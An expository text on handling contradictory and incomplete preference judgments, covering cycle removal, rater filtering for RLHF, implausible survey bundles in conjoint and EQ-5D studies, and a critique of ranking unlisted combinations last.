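Finding the minimum is difficult for large sets of judgments. Every order of the bundles makes some arrows point upwards, from a lower bundle to a higher one, and the task is to find the order that gives those arrows the smallest total weight. The 81 bundles of the socket example have about 6 × 10¹²⁰ possible orders. Good algorithms don't check them all, but the problem is NP-hard, so probably no method is both exact and fast in every case. Researchers often use a shortcut that Eades and colleagues published in 1993. It moves bundles that never lose to the front and bundles that never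 win to the back, then picks the remaining bundle with the most wins minus losses, and repeats. In the unweighted example, it puts d last and then reaches a three-way tie that this rule can't break.

The rule is well justified if contradictions are random errors. Hu and colleagues assume that the true comparisons contain no cycle and that each judge independently reverses each of them with a probability below one half. They prove that the chance of failing to recover the true comparisons then shrinks exponentially with the number of judges. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) add in *Voting with the Graph* that when every pair has a winner, the best order is the *Kemeny ranking*, which disagrees with as few judgments as possible. It is also the most probable true ranking under the Mallows model, where a ranking becomes less likely with each pair it gets wrong.

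Both teams tested the idea on language models that judge other models' answers. Hu and colleagues had the judges compare ten answers to each question. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, produced cycles on 64% of programming problems and 38% of mathematics problems. Removing the cycles raised the average score of the selected answers by 0.9 to 2 percentage points, depending on the judge. Liu and colleagues used newer judges and four answers per question, and found cycles in 5% to 9% of cases. Choosing at random within each pair would have produced cycles in 62.5% of cases. The rates in the two studies aren't comparable, because ten answers contain 120 groups of three that could form a cycle, while four answers contain only four.

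### Keeping every judgment

The alternative is to keep every judgment and fit a model that allows for errors, such as the Bradley-Terry model. For the thirty judgments above, the best-fitting scores are about 0.69 for c, 0.55 for a and 0 for b. These give the same ranking as dropping "b over c", but also show that a and c are close. However, the model predicts that the rater will choose c over b two times in three, and she actually chose b six times out of ten, so one score per bundle doesn't describe her choices well.

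Liu and colleagues compared the two approaches by training language models on judgments with the cycles removed and on Elo scores, which come from a similar formula that uses all the judgments. On the Arena-Hard test, removing the cycles gave 52.9 points and Elo gave 52.0, with a margin of error of about one point on each. With a second model, the scores were 52.5 and 50.9. Both models had scored about 49 before training. Removing the cycles also did best on average over seven measures, but its lead over Elo on Arena-Hard was too small to show which approach is better.

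Both approaches can mislead if the cycle isn't an error. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) discusses the Condorcet paradox, in which raters with consistent rankings produce a cycle as a group. Suppose three raters rank answers a, b and c as a > b > c, b > c > a, and c > a > b. Two of the three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. No reward model can match all three majorities, and dropping any one of them overrules two raters whose own rankings are consistent. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) offers a similar explanation for cycles in a single language model's choices, since the model may follow different coherent orderings on different occasions.

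Researchers should therefore look for cycles within each rater's judgments before pooling the data, and ask the rater to repeat the comparisons in any cycle they find. Cycles caused by slips will mostly disappear, but those caused by a habit, such as overlooking small differences in correctness, will recur every time.

### Leaving items out to save a principle

Sometimes a complete ranking is impossible even for someone who never makes a mistake. The best-known proof is about ranking sets of objects. For example, a language model may answer the same request differently each time, so a developer who knows how good each possible answer is, but not how likely, might want to rank sets of answers. *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory* (Geist and Endriss, 2011) describes two principles that seem obvious in this situation.

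- *Dominance* (for sets): adding an object that is better than everything in a set makes the set better, and adding one that is worse than everything in it makes the set worse.
- *Independence*: if one set is better than another, adding the same new object to both doesn't reverse the order, although it may create a tie.

In 1984 Yakar Kannai and Bezalel Peleg proved that with six or more objects, no complete and transitive ranking of all the non-empty sets satisfies both principles. Their proof numbers the objects from 1 (best) to 6 (worst) and uses the fact that the two principles make a set exactly as good as the pair of its best and worst members. For example, {3, 4, 5, 6} is exactly as good as {3, 6}. It is at least as good because {4, 5, 6} is better than {6} by dominance, and adding 3 to both cannot reverse the order. It is at most as good because {3, 4, 5} is worse than {3}, and adding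 6 to both cannot reverse that order either.

If {3} were better than {2, 5}, adding 6 to both would make {3, 6} at least as good as {2, 5, 6}. Filling in the middle members, {3, 4, 5, 6} would be at least as good as {2, 3, 4, 5, 6}, which violates dominance because 2 is better than everything in the first set. So {2, 5} is at least as good as {3}, and therefore better than {4}. Adding 1 to both makes {1, 2, 5} at least as good as {1, 4}. Filling in again, {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} is at least as good as {1, 2, 3, 4}. This also violates dominance, because 5 is worse than everything in the second set.

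Six objects form 63 non-empty sets, and Maly (2022) reports in *Ranking Sets of Objects* that leaving just {5, 6} out of the ranking removes the contradiction between the principles. Without {5, 6}, the proof can't get from {6} to {4, 5, 6} by adding one better object at a time. By symmetry, leaving out {1, 2} also works. Leaving out a set that contains both 1 and 6 doesn't help, because the proof uses no such set.

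The conflict also does not arise when the sets have no members in common or when there are five or fewer objects. A partial ranking avoids it if one set ranks above another only when its best and worst members are each at least as good as the other set's, and at least one is better. This leaves {1, 3} and {2} unranked. Maly proves that it is very hard in general to tell whether a collection of sets avoids the conflict for every order of the objects, probably harder than finding a minimum feedback arc set. People are also bad at spotting such conflicts. A computer search by Geist and Endriss over combinations of 20 principles found 84 impossibility theorems, including one for a combination that economists had published as consistent.

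The theorem supports part of the proposal by showing that leaving out one well-chosen item can make two attractive principles compatible. But it is about sets of outcomes, and the same problem doesn't arise for bundles of attributes. Any additive model with sensible part-worths ranks all 81 bundles and respects dominance between them. The theorem also doesn't support bottom placement, because putting the omitted set back anywhere in the ranking, including at the bottom, brings back the contradiction.

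### Necessary and possible preferences

Many models may fit the judgments that a researcher decides to keep. A preference is *necessary* if it holds in all of these models and *possible* if it holds in at least one. Suppose she has dropped "b over c" from the cycle. Then "c over b" is necessary, since c beats a and a beats b. If the models only have to avoid cycles, both "b over d" and "d over b" are possible. If they must also satisfy dominance, "b over d" becomes necessary, because b is more correct and has a better tone. Stronger assumptions make more preferences necessary, but these additional preferences are only as reliable as the assumptions.

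A linear program can check whether "A over B" is necessary in an additive model. It finds the compatible part-worths that maximise B's score minus A's. If A still scores higher, the preference is necessary.

Gilbert, Ouaguenouni and colleagues (2022) prove in *Cautious Learning of Multiattribute Preferences* that, for a given form of model, new judgments never remove a necessary preference as long as some version of the model still fits. Discarding judgments can therefore make a necessary preference uncertain but can't reverse it. This guarantee doesn't cover a choice between rival subsets. "a over b" is necessary if the researcher drops "c over a", but "b over a" is necessary if she drops "a over b" instead. Only "a over d" and "c over d" hold in all three cases, plus "b over d" if she assumes dominance. The most cautious option is to report that d is worst and leave the other three unranked.

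This kind of caution can improve predictions. Gilbert and colleagues predicted which of two films a person would rate higher, using data from 50 people and descriptions of the films by genre. Their method made a prediction for 60% of pairs, and 76% of those predictions were right. A linear regression that made a prediction for every pair was right 55% of the time. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, which counts any prediction as wrong if the person gave both films the same rating, so a method that always makes a prediction gets every tie wrong.

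Abstaining is less of a drawback if someone only needs to make a decision. Jansen and colleagues show that under certain conditions, a person can find the best action without ranking all possible outcomes.

### Errors that leave no cycle

A consistent subset can still contain many mistakes, because most errors don't produce a cycle. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers, treats a group of three answers as untestable if one of them wins both of its comparisons, since the remaining comparison can't complete a cycle. On its test, AI judges violated transitivity in 4.7% to 15.3% of cases.

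Asking the same question twice is a more direct check. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how language models should use what they remember about a user, ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer as before in 68% of them.

Suppose each rater has a complete ranking of the bundles and independently gives the wrong answer to one question in five. She would then give the same answer to a repeated question 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, as in the study. When comparing three bundles, she would produce a cycle in 16% of cases. Her judgments would look consistent in the other 84%, but about 39% of those cases would contain at least one error. These figures are rough, because real errors are surely more common for close pairs than for easy ones, but removing cycles would still leave many errors in the data.

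### Removing inconsistent raters

Researchers can also remove whole raters. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that researchers should check whether raters' answers express preferences at all before combining those answers to train a language model by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Some people apparently rate inconsistently. One person rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a friendly reply, at 10, 50 and 100 points out of 100 on three occasions. Another gave two similar requests for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems harm ratings of 100 and 0. When the same person rated two requests that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

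They then examined the effect of removing the least consistent raters from PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests are. The more consistent half gave ratings about 13 points higher on average, and removing inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. So inconsistency doesn't average out, and a developer who ignores it may end up with a more permissive model.

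The stricter verdicts aren't necessarily right. The researchers measured inconsistency by how much a person's ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm, compared with random selections of the same person's ratings. But some requests within a theme are worse than others, so someone who carefully distinguishes mild requests from severe ones will look less consistent than someone who condemns them all. In simulations with five raters per request, drawing all five from the more consistent half changed 17 verdicts, and drawing them from the less consistent half changed 11. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering or weighting raters by consistency leads to better reward models.

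A common objection to filtering is that it selects certain kinds of people, and this objection is strongest when researchers remove raters for disagreeing with others. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) found three datasets whose creators had done this, and *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of 346 papers on data annotation, lists "post-hoc filtering as diversity-washing" among its concerns. *ARTICLE* (2024) proposes checking instead whether raters agree with themselves, so that people with unusual but stable views stay in the data. Ghafouri and colleagues took a similar approach and found that age, education, politics and other traits hardly predicted inconsistency. Their filter would probably not exclude any particular demographic group, but it would still mostly exclude people with more permissive views about harm.

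Filtering also favours easy cases. In the memory study, people repeated 73.9% of their "much better" judgments but only 58.6% of their "slightly better" ones, and the researchers then tested their models on only the "much better" pairs. One would expect such a gap, but the percentages imply small samples of 46 and 29 comparisons, so it could be due to chance. A reward model that does well on such a test may still fail when two options are nearly equally good.

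Dropping judgments to break cycles has the same bias, because people contradict themselves most often when two bundles are close in value. The remaining judgments will include too many pairs where one bundle is clearly better, and researchers could have predicted many of those from dominance alone. In the socket example, they need raters mainly to judge trade-offs, such as how much correctness to give up for a warmer tone.

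## Impossible and implausible combinations

Contradictions can occur within a single bundle as well as between judgments. For example, an answer cannot both refuse to help and give full instructions. Researchers often exclude such bundles from their surveys, and some also exclude bundles that merely look odd. The case for excluding the odd ones is much weaker, because people disagree about which bundles are odd and because excluding them can change the results.

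### Four reasons to call a bundle impossible

A bundle is *logically impossible* if the definitions of its levels exclude one another, so which bundles are impossible depends on how the designer words the levels.

A bundle is *unobserved* if it has never appeared in the records, but it may still occur. If something doesn't happen in *n* independent observations, its true frequency could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Suppose a developer reads 10,000 answers about household repairs and finds none that refuses the request but still gives partial instructions. Up to about 3 in 10,000 answers could still have this form, so a model that answers a million repair questions a day could produce up to about 300 of them daily.

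A bundle is *rare* if it occurs, but not often. Rare answers can matter a great deal. For example, an accurate guide without a warning is dangerous even if a model seldom writes such a guide.

A bundle is *hard to imagine* if a rater can't picture it, which depends on the rater. Bagust (2013), in *Improving valuation sampling of EQ-5D health states*, calls a health state plausible if members of the public can imagine circumstances that would produce it. He concedes that this depends on the imagination of people who are mostly in good health.

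Designers and raters can easily sort the same bundles differently.

| Bundle | What the designer thinks | What a rater might think |
|---|---|---|
| right, refusal, full instructions, neutral | Impossible, because a refusal withholds the instructions | Familiar, because she has seen models decline and then list every step |
| right, refusal, partial instructions, warm | Implausible | Normal, because a good electrician would tell a caller to switch off the power and wait for a visit |
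| right, no warning, full instructions, neutral | Ordinary | Impossible, because a full guide that never mentions the power supply isn't right |
| wrong, refusal, brief pointer, cold | Ordinary | Hard to imagine, because she can't see what a refusal could get wrong |

The third bundle causes the most trouble because the designer has no reason to expect a problem. A rater who thinks "right" includes safety will read the answer as only partly right, and so will judge a different bundle from the one the designer intended. The designer could prevent this by defining "right" as "every statement in the answer is true", so that a missing warning counts only under the caution attribute.

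### What students called implausible

The best evidence on how far people agree about plausibility comes from the Chinese students who together rated all 3,125 EQ-5D-5L states (Yang, 2018, *Improving the Design of EQ-5D Value Set Studies for China and Beyond*). Each of the 1,600 students rated about 200 states. Two weeks later, 890 of them went through the same states and marked each one as implausible or not. Yang then interviewed 21 of them about their reasons.

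At least 46 students judged each state. For 910 states, or 29% of the total, more than half of them called the state implausible. The share was highest for 55111, at about 93%. This state describes someone who can't walk, wash or dress but has no problems with usual activities, pain or anxiety. Nobody called 33333 implausible, which has moderate problems on every attribute.

The students unanimously accepted only four states and unanimously rejected none. A researcher who excluded every state that any student found implausible would therefore have four left.

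Most of the rejected states combined an extreme problem on one attribute with no problem on another. Being unable to walk while having no problems with usual activities multiplied the odds of rejection by 3.5, but having extreme anxiety with no pain made almost no difference to the odds. In the interviews, some students said that usual activities include walking and washing, so a problem with either must also be a problem with usual activities. Others read the order of the attributes as a chain of causes and concluded that a person with no problems on the first four had no reason to be anxious. A few rejected 11111 and 55555 because they thought nobody's health could be perfect or completely bad.

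*Implausible* had no fixed meaning in this study, so some of the disagreement may have been about what the word meant. All the students had some education in a health subject, and other people might disagree more, or about different states.

*How Prevalent Are Implausible EQ-5D-5L Health States and How Do They Affect Valuation?* (2019) reports that, for the average state, students who found it implausible valued it 0.9 points lower out of 100 than students who didn't. This difference is small, given that the models in the earlier comparison of designs typically missed the average rating by more than three points. Some of it may reflect differences between students. Those who found many states implausible have more influence on the "implausible" averages, so if they also tend to give low scores, a gap would appear even if implausibility had no effect.

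The interviews give a better reason for concern, because some students dealt with an implausible state by looking only at its worst problem. Others changed it in their heads until it made sense. If a student assumes that the person in state 55111 must have trouble with usual activities, the researcher records a value for 55111 that belongs to a state like 55411. States with and without problems in usual activities will then get values that are too close together, and an additive model will underestimate how much usual activities matter.

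### What patients reported

Students' opinions can't show which states occur. In *Implausible states*, Marten, Mulhern and colleagues (2020) looked at the health reported by 1,639,453 adults in a survey of people registered with family doctors in England. About 36% reported no problems, and 33 states accounted for 80% of the respondents. Still, 2,707 of the 3,125 states occurred at least once. If the respondents were a random sample, each of the 418 missing states could affect up to about two people in a million.

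The five attributes have 250 possible pairs of levels from different attributes, and all 250 occurred in the English data. An Australian study of the older three-level questionnaire had excluded states that combined the worst level of mobility with no problems in self-care, but 24,173 people in the English data reported severe or extreme mobility problems and no problems with self-care. The rarest pair was severe problems with self-care and no problems with usual activities, which 122 people reported.

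Some of these reports must be mistakes. Each of 274 states was reported by only one person, so a single wrong tick could account for any of them. Marten and colleagues conclude that survey data can't distinguish very rare states from physically impossible ones. But mistakes are unlikely to explain 24,173 reports.

Marten and colleagues also tested whether excluding states affects the estimated values. They used an earlier study in which 800 people in the UK chose between pairs of lives, each with a health state and a length from six months to ten years. The study had 120 pairs, and each exclusion rule removed roughly a quarter of them.

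| Basis of the rule | Combinations removed |
|---|---|
| British researcher's judgment | Severe or extreme problems with mobility or self-care, but none with usual activities |
| Australian researchers' judgment | Severe or extreme problems with mobility, but none with usual activities or none with self-care |
| Rarest combinations in the survey | Four combinations of moderate to extreme self-care problems with slight or no problems in usual activities |
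| Most common combinations among the 418 missing states | Severe self-care problems, extreme pain, or severe or extreme anxiety, but no problems with usual activities |

The four rules changed the estimated values in different ways. In some models, extreme anxiety was worse than being unable to do one's usual activities, and in others it was not. The two rules based on survey data also gave different results, so knowing which states are rare isn't enough to decide which to exclude. When the researchers instead removed random combinations 100 times and averaged the results, the values stayed close to those from the full data.

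This comparison exaggerates the effect of the four rules. Random errors mostly cancel out in an average of 100 results but not in a single result, so one random exclusion might have changed the values just as much. The data were also noisy. Even with all 120 pairs, the model implied that moderate pain was better than slight pain. All four rules target usual activities, so it is not surprising that its values changed the most.

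Marten and colleagues advise against routinely removing implausible states and suggest telling participants that real people have reported the states they will see. The patients' reports support this advice better than the re-estimated values do. A health service needs values for states that thousands of people are in, even if those states seem implausible to a survey designer.

### Odd candidates and odd immigrants

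If implausible bundles distract or annoy people, they could also impair judgments of ordinary bundles. Political scientists looked for such effects in 2022 by tracking people's eyes as they chose between imaginary political candidates and between imaginary immigrants. Each of the 147 participants made 60 choices between pairs of candidates and 60 between pairs of immigrants. Each profile had eight attributes, and an eye-tracker recorded the participant's gaze 60 times a second.

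The 60 choices came in four sets of 15. One set had no odd combinations. Another included unusual ones, such as a female construction worker, and a third included ones that made little sense, such as a medical doctor with only an undergraduate degree. The last set included both kinds, and between 72% and 79% of its profiles contained at least one.

Odd combinations made almost no difference to how people looked at profiles or chose between them. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of odd combinations changed how often people looked at a profile by less than 0.04 standard deviations. People looked at some odd attributes slightly more and at others slightly less, without any clear pattern. The attributes affected their choices in much the same way whether a profile had many odd combinations or few, and people showed no sign of becoming less attentive as they saw more odd profiles.

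The participants were mostly students, 79% were Democrats or leaned Democratic, and they sat in a laboratory in front of an eye-tracker. They were probably more attentive than people who fill in a survey at home, so any effect of odd profiles had a good chance of showing up. Opposite reactions could still have cancelled out, for example if some participants studied the odd profiles closely and others skipped them.

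A difference in tasks may explain why these results seem to contradict the Chinese interviews, in which students said that implausible states were hard to value. A student rating a single health state has to imagine a whole life and give it a number, whereas a voter choosing between two candidates can compare them one attribute at a time without asking whether either could exist. The researchers think their participants did roughly this, because people who combined the attributes into a picture of a person should have reacted when the picture made no sense. The measured effects are also closer than the interviews suggest, since the students' ratings fell by less than one point in 100.

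Odd bundles probably don't spoil a survey of comparisons, but people's answers about those bundles may mean little. A rater choosing between "right, refusal, full instructions, warm" and "wrong, refusal, full instructions, warm" will pick the first without noticing that neither can exist. Her choice shows that she prefers correct answers, which the researcher could have learned from ordinary bundles, but not how she would value a refusal with full instructions, since no such response is possible.

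### How the bundles shown change an average

Impossible and implausible bundles can also distort a study's results when every rater answers sensibly, because most studies report averages. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (2014), introduced the usual one, the *average marginal component effect*. It measures how much changing one attribute from level t₀ to level t₁ raises the probability that people choose a bundle, averaged over everything else they see:

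effect = Σᵣ [P(chosen with t₁ and r) − P(chosen with t₀ and r)] × P(r).

Here, r is one combination of the bundle's other attributes and all of its rival's attributes, and P(r) is the weight of r in the average. Unless the experiment uses other weights, P(r) is how often r appears.

Suppose a study of the socket example varies only caution and detail, with two levels of detail. It shows the five possible bundles equally often, and raters choose each one over the alternatives at these rates.

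| | Full instructions | Brief pointer | Effect of full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 80% | 60% | +20 points |
| No warning | 40% | 55% | −15 points |
| Refusal | impossible | 15% | undefined |

For answers that aren't refusals, the average effect of full instructions depends on how common warnings are. If half of the answers have one, the effect is 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 15 = 2.5 points. If 80% do, it is 13 points, and if 20% do, it is −8 points. The raters and their preferences are the same in all three cases. (These sums keep the rival answers fixed.)

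Including the impossible bundle would distort the average. If raters preferred it to a plain refusal by 20 points, and all three levels of caution had equal weight, the average effect would be (20 − 15 + 20)/3 = 8.3 points. Most of the increase from 2.5 points would come from an answer that no model can write.

Excluding the impossible bundle is called *restricted randomisation*, and it can distort simple comparisons. Raters chose answers with full instructions 60% of the time on average, and answers with a brief pointer 43.3% of the time. The 16.7-point difference greatly overstates the effect of full instructions, because a third of the brief answers were unpopular refusals and none of the full ones were. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) notes that a simple regression may not give the average effect when a design restricts which levels can appear together, although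 researchers can still calculate it by comparing answers that match on the other attributes and then averaging the differences with the right weights.

A fair comparison usually requires discarding data. *Estimating Heterogeneous Causal Effects of High-Dimensional Treatments* (2022) gives the example of a study of immigrants that excludes doctors whose education ended in fourth grade. To compare doctors with other professions fairly, the researchers also have to drop everyone else who left school in fourth grade. In the full socket example, removing the nine impossible bundles leaves 72. To compare the three levels of detail, a researcher would also have to drop the 18 remaining refusals, a quarter of those 72.

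De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai show in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis* (2022) that the choice of weights can matter in practice. They found that 88% of the conjoint studies published in political science journals between 2014 and 2018 showed every level of an attribute equally often. In one such study, 1,583 Americans chose between candidates with 13 attributes, and being a woman made almost no difference to a congressional candidate's chance of being chosen (−0.09 percentage points). But two thirds of the study's Republican candidates were neutral or pro-choice on abortion, compared with 3 of the 296 Republicans then in Congress.

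De la Cuesta and colleagues recalculated the effect of being a woman for candidates who resembled real members of Congress. It helped Democrats by 5.69 points and hurt Republicans by 1.98 points. For presidential candidates, the recalculation changed little, because the effect of gender hardly depended on the other attributes. Weighting combinations to match the real world matters only if the attributes interact and the combinations in the study differ from real ones.

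The new figures rely on a model, because nobody repeated the experiment with realistic candidates. De la Cuesta and colleagues fitted a model with interactions between every pair of attributes to the original answers and used it to simulate new ones. When they instead calculated the effects directly from the coefficients of a similar model, the estimates were similar but had far wider margins of error.

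These results are compatible with the eye-tracking study, even though its participants seemed to judge each attribute separately. The shift for Democratic women came from many small interactions, and the candidate's party accounted for less than a fifth of it. A study that tests one interaction at a time could easily miss effects that small.

### What a designer can do

A designer should leave out logically impossible bundles. When a bundle describes an AI answer, a simple test is to try to write that answer. If the writer succeeds, the bundle is possible, and raters can read the text instead of imagining it. If the writer can't do it without changing what one of the levels means, the designer should leave the bundle out.

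Leaving out every combination that looks odd would exclude many more states. Removing every EQ-5D-5L state that combines no problems on one attribute with severe or extreme problems on another would eliminate 1,890 of the 3,125 states. Predictions for rare states would also get worse. In another study, Yang had 126 students rate all 243 states of the three-level questionnaire and then checked how well a model could predict the ratings from 18 randomly selected states.

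| States the selection could include | Typical error for common states | Typical error for rare states |
|---|---|---|
| Common states only | 0.056 | 0.063 |
| All states | 0.055 | 0.043 |

Using only common states increased the prediction error for rare states by about half and didn't improve predictions for common ones. Like the test with all 3,125 states, this one concerns averages, not individuals, but it undermines the idea that surveys should use only common states. Yang suggests first choosing an efficient design and then picking whichever of its equivalent versions has the most plausible states.

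The designer can also merge attributes so that impossible bundles never arise. If she combines caution and detail into one attribute, which helps with interactions too, she can leave out "refusal with full instructions". She can then vary the eight remaining levels independently of correctness and tone, and a simple regression would again give the right averages. An additive model would need 11 free numbers instead of 8.

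De la Cuesta and colleagues instead link attributes through probabilities. Researchers with data on real bundles can show each bundle as often as it occurs. If they know only how common each level is, they can draw each attribute's level separately, but this can produce impossible bundles. For example, if 30% of answers are refusals and 40% give full instructions, drawing these levels separately would make 12% of answers do both. Researchers who care mainly about one attribute can show its levels equally often and draw the other attributes from realistic bundles. An AI developer could count how often each bundle occurs in a model's current answers, but training will change those frequencies, so it would be sensible to calculate the effects for several plausible sets of frequencies.

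Finally, the designer can let raters mark a bundle as impossible. This would reveal disagreements like those in the socket table and show which judgments to treat with caution. The mark should be separate from "can't choose", because raters may find two bundles incomparable even when they can picture both. The form should still ask raters who use the mark to compare the bundles if they can. Some of the Chinese students became reluctant to make an effort once they had decided that a state was implausible, and letting raters skip the question would reward that reluctance. If many raters mark a bundle that the designer considers ordinary, she should ask a few of them what they think its levels mean, and reword the levels before collecting more data.

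## The argument for ranking unlisted combinations last

After a researcher drops contradictory judgments and leaves out impossible bundles, the ranking still has gaps. *Bottom placement* fills them by putting every unranked bundle below all the ranked ones. The argument for this is sound for impossible bundles if people use the ranking only to pick the best available option. It doesn't cover bundles that could occur but that nobody has judged. Placing even impossible bundles last can distort a model fitted to the ranking.

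### The argument in four steps

1. Nobody ever gets to choose a bundle that can't occur.
2. The right choice depends only on how the available bundles rank against one another.
3. The position of all the other bundles therefore makes no difference, and we can put them wherever we like.
4. The bottom is a simple place for them, and putting them there makes the ranking complete and transitive.

The construction numbers the ranked bundles 1, 2, 3 and so on from worst to best, gives tied bundles the same number, and gives every unranked bundle 0. The resulting ranking is complete and transitive because the ordering of numbers is. If the rater's own ranking has gaps, they must be filled first, which Szpilrajn's theorem guarantees is possible.

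In the socket example, suppose a rater has ranked all 72 possible answers and a program always picks the highest-ranked answer available. The nine impossible answers are never available, so their ranks don't affect the program's choices. All four steps hold in this case.

They would still hold if the nine bundles had the number 100 instead of 0. The argument shows that the bottom is a permissible place, but not that it is better than the top or the middle. The best reason to prefer the bottom is caution. If a supposedly impossible answer turns up, a program that places it at the bottom won't pick it while any ranked answer is available, whereas one that places it at the top will pick it every time. This precaution is sensible as long as at least one of the ranked answers is acceptable.

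Protection from exploitation is a weaker reason to rank unlisted combinations last. *Why Universal Comparability of Utility?*, an online discussion, is about whether an agent can realistically have a preference between any two states of the world. One participant argues that gaps in an agent's preferences are dangerous only if someone could push the agent into a region where its choices have no consistent order, then lead it through a cycle of trades that each lose it a little. Ranking unlisted combinations last rules out such cycles, but so does every other way of completing the ranking. It also lets a swindler exploit the agent with a single trade, because the agent would pay to exchange a harmless unlisted combination for the most dangerous listed one.

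### What can occur may change

A ranking may stay in use long after the researcher has decided which bundles are possible. Participants in the same discussion disagree about how much this matters. One says that an agent needs values only for the states it has to decide between. Another replies that nobody can tell in advance which decisions will come up, so an agent benefits from being able to decide in every situation, even after a discovery in physics. The reply gives a good reason to plan for unlisted bundles, but not to rank them last.

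For example, a designer might add a fourth level of caution, "checks a photo of the wiring first". A model that accepts only text can't do this, so she marks every bundle with that level as impossible and ranks it last. If the next model accepts images and its developers train it on the old ranking, they will discourage what may be the safest way to answer.

Loosening a definition, such as that of "refusal", can also make an impossible bundle possible. Researchers can limit the harm by storing placements separately from raters' judgments, because in a single list of numbers a 0 for "impossible" looks the same as a 0 for "terrible". If a bundle becomes possible, researchers can remove its placement and ask raters about it.

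### Bundles that nobody has seen

The argument concerns bundles that can't occur, but the proposal puts every unranked bundle last, and most of these may be possible. For example, a rater might rank 30 of the 72 possible answers, including the wrong guide, written in a warm tone, that could get someone killed. If she never saw "right, warning, partial instructions, neutral", putting unranked answers last places this harmless and useful answer below the dangerous one.

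Such errors would be common. Placing 42 possible answers below 30 ranked ones adds 30 × 42 = 1,260 comparisons that the rater never made. If the 30 were selected at random and she has no ties, on average half of these comparisons will be wrong, and there is a 58% chance (42/72) that her favourite answer is among the 42 at the bottom.

Many of these errors are easy to spot. If she has ranked "right, warning, full instructions, neutral" and always prefers a warm tone, the warm version must rank higher even if she hasn't seen it, but bottom placement ranks it lower. Bottom placement also treats all unranked bundles as equally good, so an unranked right answer ties with an unranked wrong one that is otherwise the same.

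Leaving out bundles because of contradictions can be even worse. A rater might prefer three excellent bundles to all the others, but make comparisons among the three that form a cycle. A researcher who ranks only the bundles without contradictions, and puts the rest at the bottom, would place the rater's three favourites last. The cycle is evidence that the three are close in value, not that they are bad. Tying them for first place would lose much less information.

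Ranking unlisted combinations last also leaves open how much worse they are, which matters when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose one way of training a model always produces answers worth 5, while another produces answers worth 8 nine times in ten and an unlisted kind of answer the rest of the time. If the unlisted answer is worth 0, the second method averages 7.2 and is better. If it is worth −30, the second method averages 4.2 and the first is better. Both 0 and −30 put the unlisted answer below every listed one, so the ranking can't settle which method to use.

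### Fitting an additive model to the completed ranking

Step 2 assumes that people read their choice directly from the ranking. Researchers usually fit a model to the ranking first, and the value of an impossible bundle can then change the order of the possible ones.

In a small example, responses vary on two features, full instructions and a refusal. A rater scores a brief pointer without a refusal at 0, a brief pointer with a refusal at 1, and full instructions without a refusal at 2. No response can both give full instructions and refuse, so the researcher sets the value of that combination to −1, below all the others.

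| | Brief pointer | Full instructions |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal | 0 | 2 |
| Refusal | 1 | −1 (impossible) |

With one value in each cell, the least-squares effect of a feature is the average with it minus the average without it.

- Full instructions: (2 − 1)/2 − (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 − 0.5 = 0
- Refusal: (1 − 1)/2 − (0 + 2)/2 = 0 − 1 = −1

The rater thinks a refusal is better than a brief pointer alone, but the fitted model ranks the refusal lower. The model also assigns no benefit to full instructions, which she liked best.

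A different value at the bottom wouldn't help. If the impossible bundle has the value *v*, the effect of full instructions is (1 + *v*)/2 and the effect of a refusal is (*v* − 1)/2. The effect of a refusal is negative whenever *v* is below 1, so every value below the rater's lowest score of 0 reverses her preference for refusals. At −10, the effects are −4.5 and −5.5, and the model also ranks full instructions below a brief pointer. Only *v* = 3 gives the correct effects of 2 and 1. An additive model predicts this value from the other three, so the researcher can get the right effects by leaving the impossible bundle out of the data.

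The estimates are still distorted in the full socket example, where only nine of the 81 bundles are impossible. The rater whose part-worths appeared earlier values full instructions 3 points above a brief pointer, and a refusal 1 point above no warning. The impossible bundles would have averaged 9.33 points for this rater, so setting them all to −1 lowers them by an average of 10.33. They make up a third of all bundles with full instructions and a third of all bundles with a refusal, so the average for each of these levels falls by 10.33/3 = 3.44 points. The estimated value of full instructions over a brief pointer therefore falls from 3 to −0.44, and that of a refusal over no warning falls from 1 to −2.44. The effects of correctness and tone each shrink by a ninth.

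Valuing caution and detail together would confine most of the distortion to the impossible combination, which would then have its own value. The estimated effects of correctness and tone would still shrink by a ninth, because the bottom value is the same for right and wrong answers. Real surveys may contain a mild form of this distortion if raters mark bundles down for being implausible, as the Chinese students perhaps did.

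Entering the placements as comparisons creates a similar problem. If the researcher records each of the 72 possible bundles as preferred to each of the nine impossible ones, this adds 648 invented judgments to perhaps 200 real ones.

### Combining several raters

Ranking unlisted combinations last can also change the result when researchers combine rankings. Under the *Borda count*, a common method, each rater's first choice among three options gets 2 points, the second 1 and the third 0. The option with the most points wins.

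Suppose two raters prefer answer W to answer X and never see answer Y. Three others prefer X to Y and never see W. Placing the unseen answer last gives the first two raters the ranking W, X, Y and the other three the ranking X, Y, W.

| Raters | Their judgment | Completed ranking | W | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | W over X | W, X, Y | 2 each | 1 each | 0 |
| 3 | X over Y | X, Y, W | 0 | 2 each | 1 each |
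| Total | | | 4 | 8 | 3 |

Everyone who compared W with X preferred W, but X wins easily because the three raters who never saw W count as having ranked it last. W would do even worse under a majority vote on each pair, losing to both X and Y by three votes to two.

If we count only real judgments, giving an option 1 point for each win and −1 for each loss, W gets 2, X gets 1 and Y gets −3. W then wins, but on little evidence. The other three raters might have put W last if they had seen it, in which case X should win. The researcher needs to show W to more people, but can't tell this from the completed rankings because they contain no gaps.

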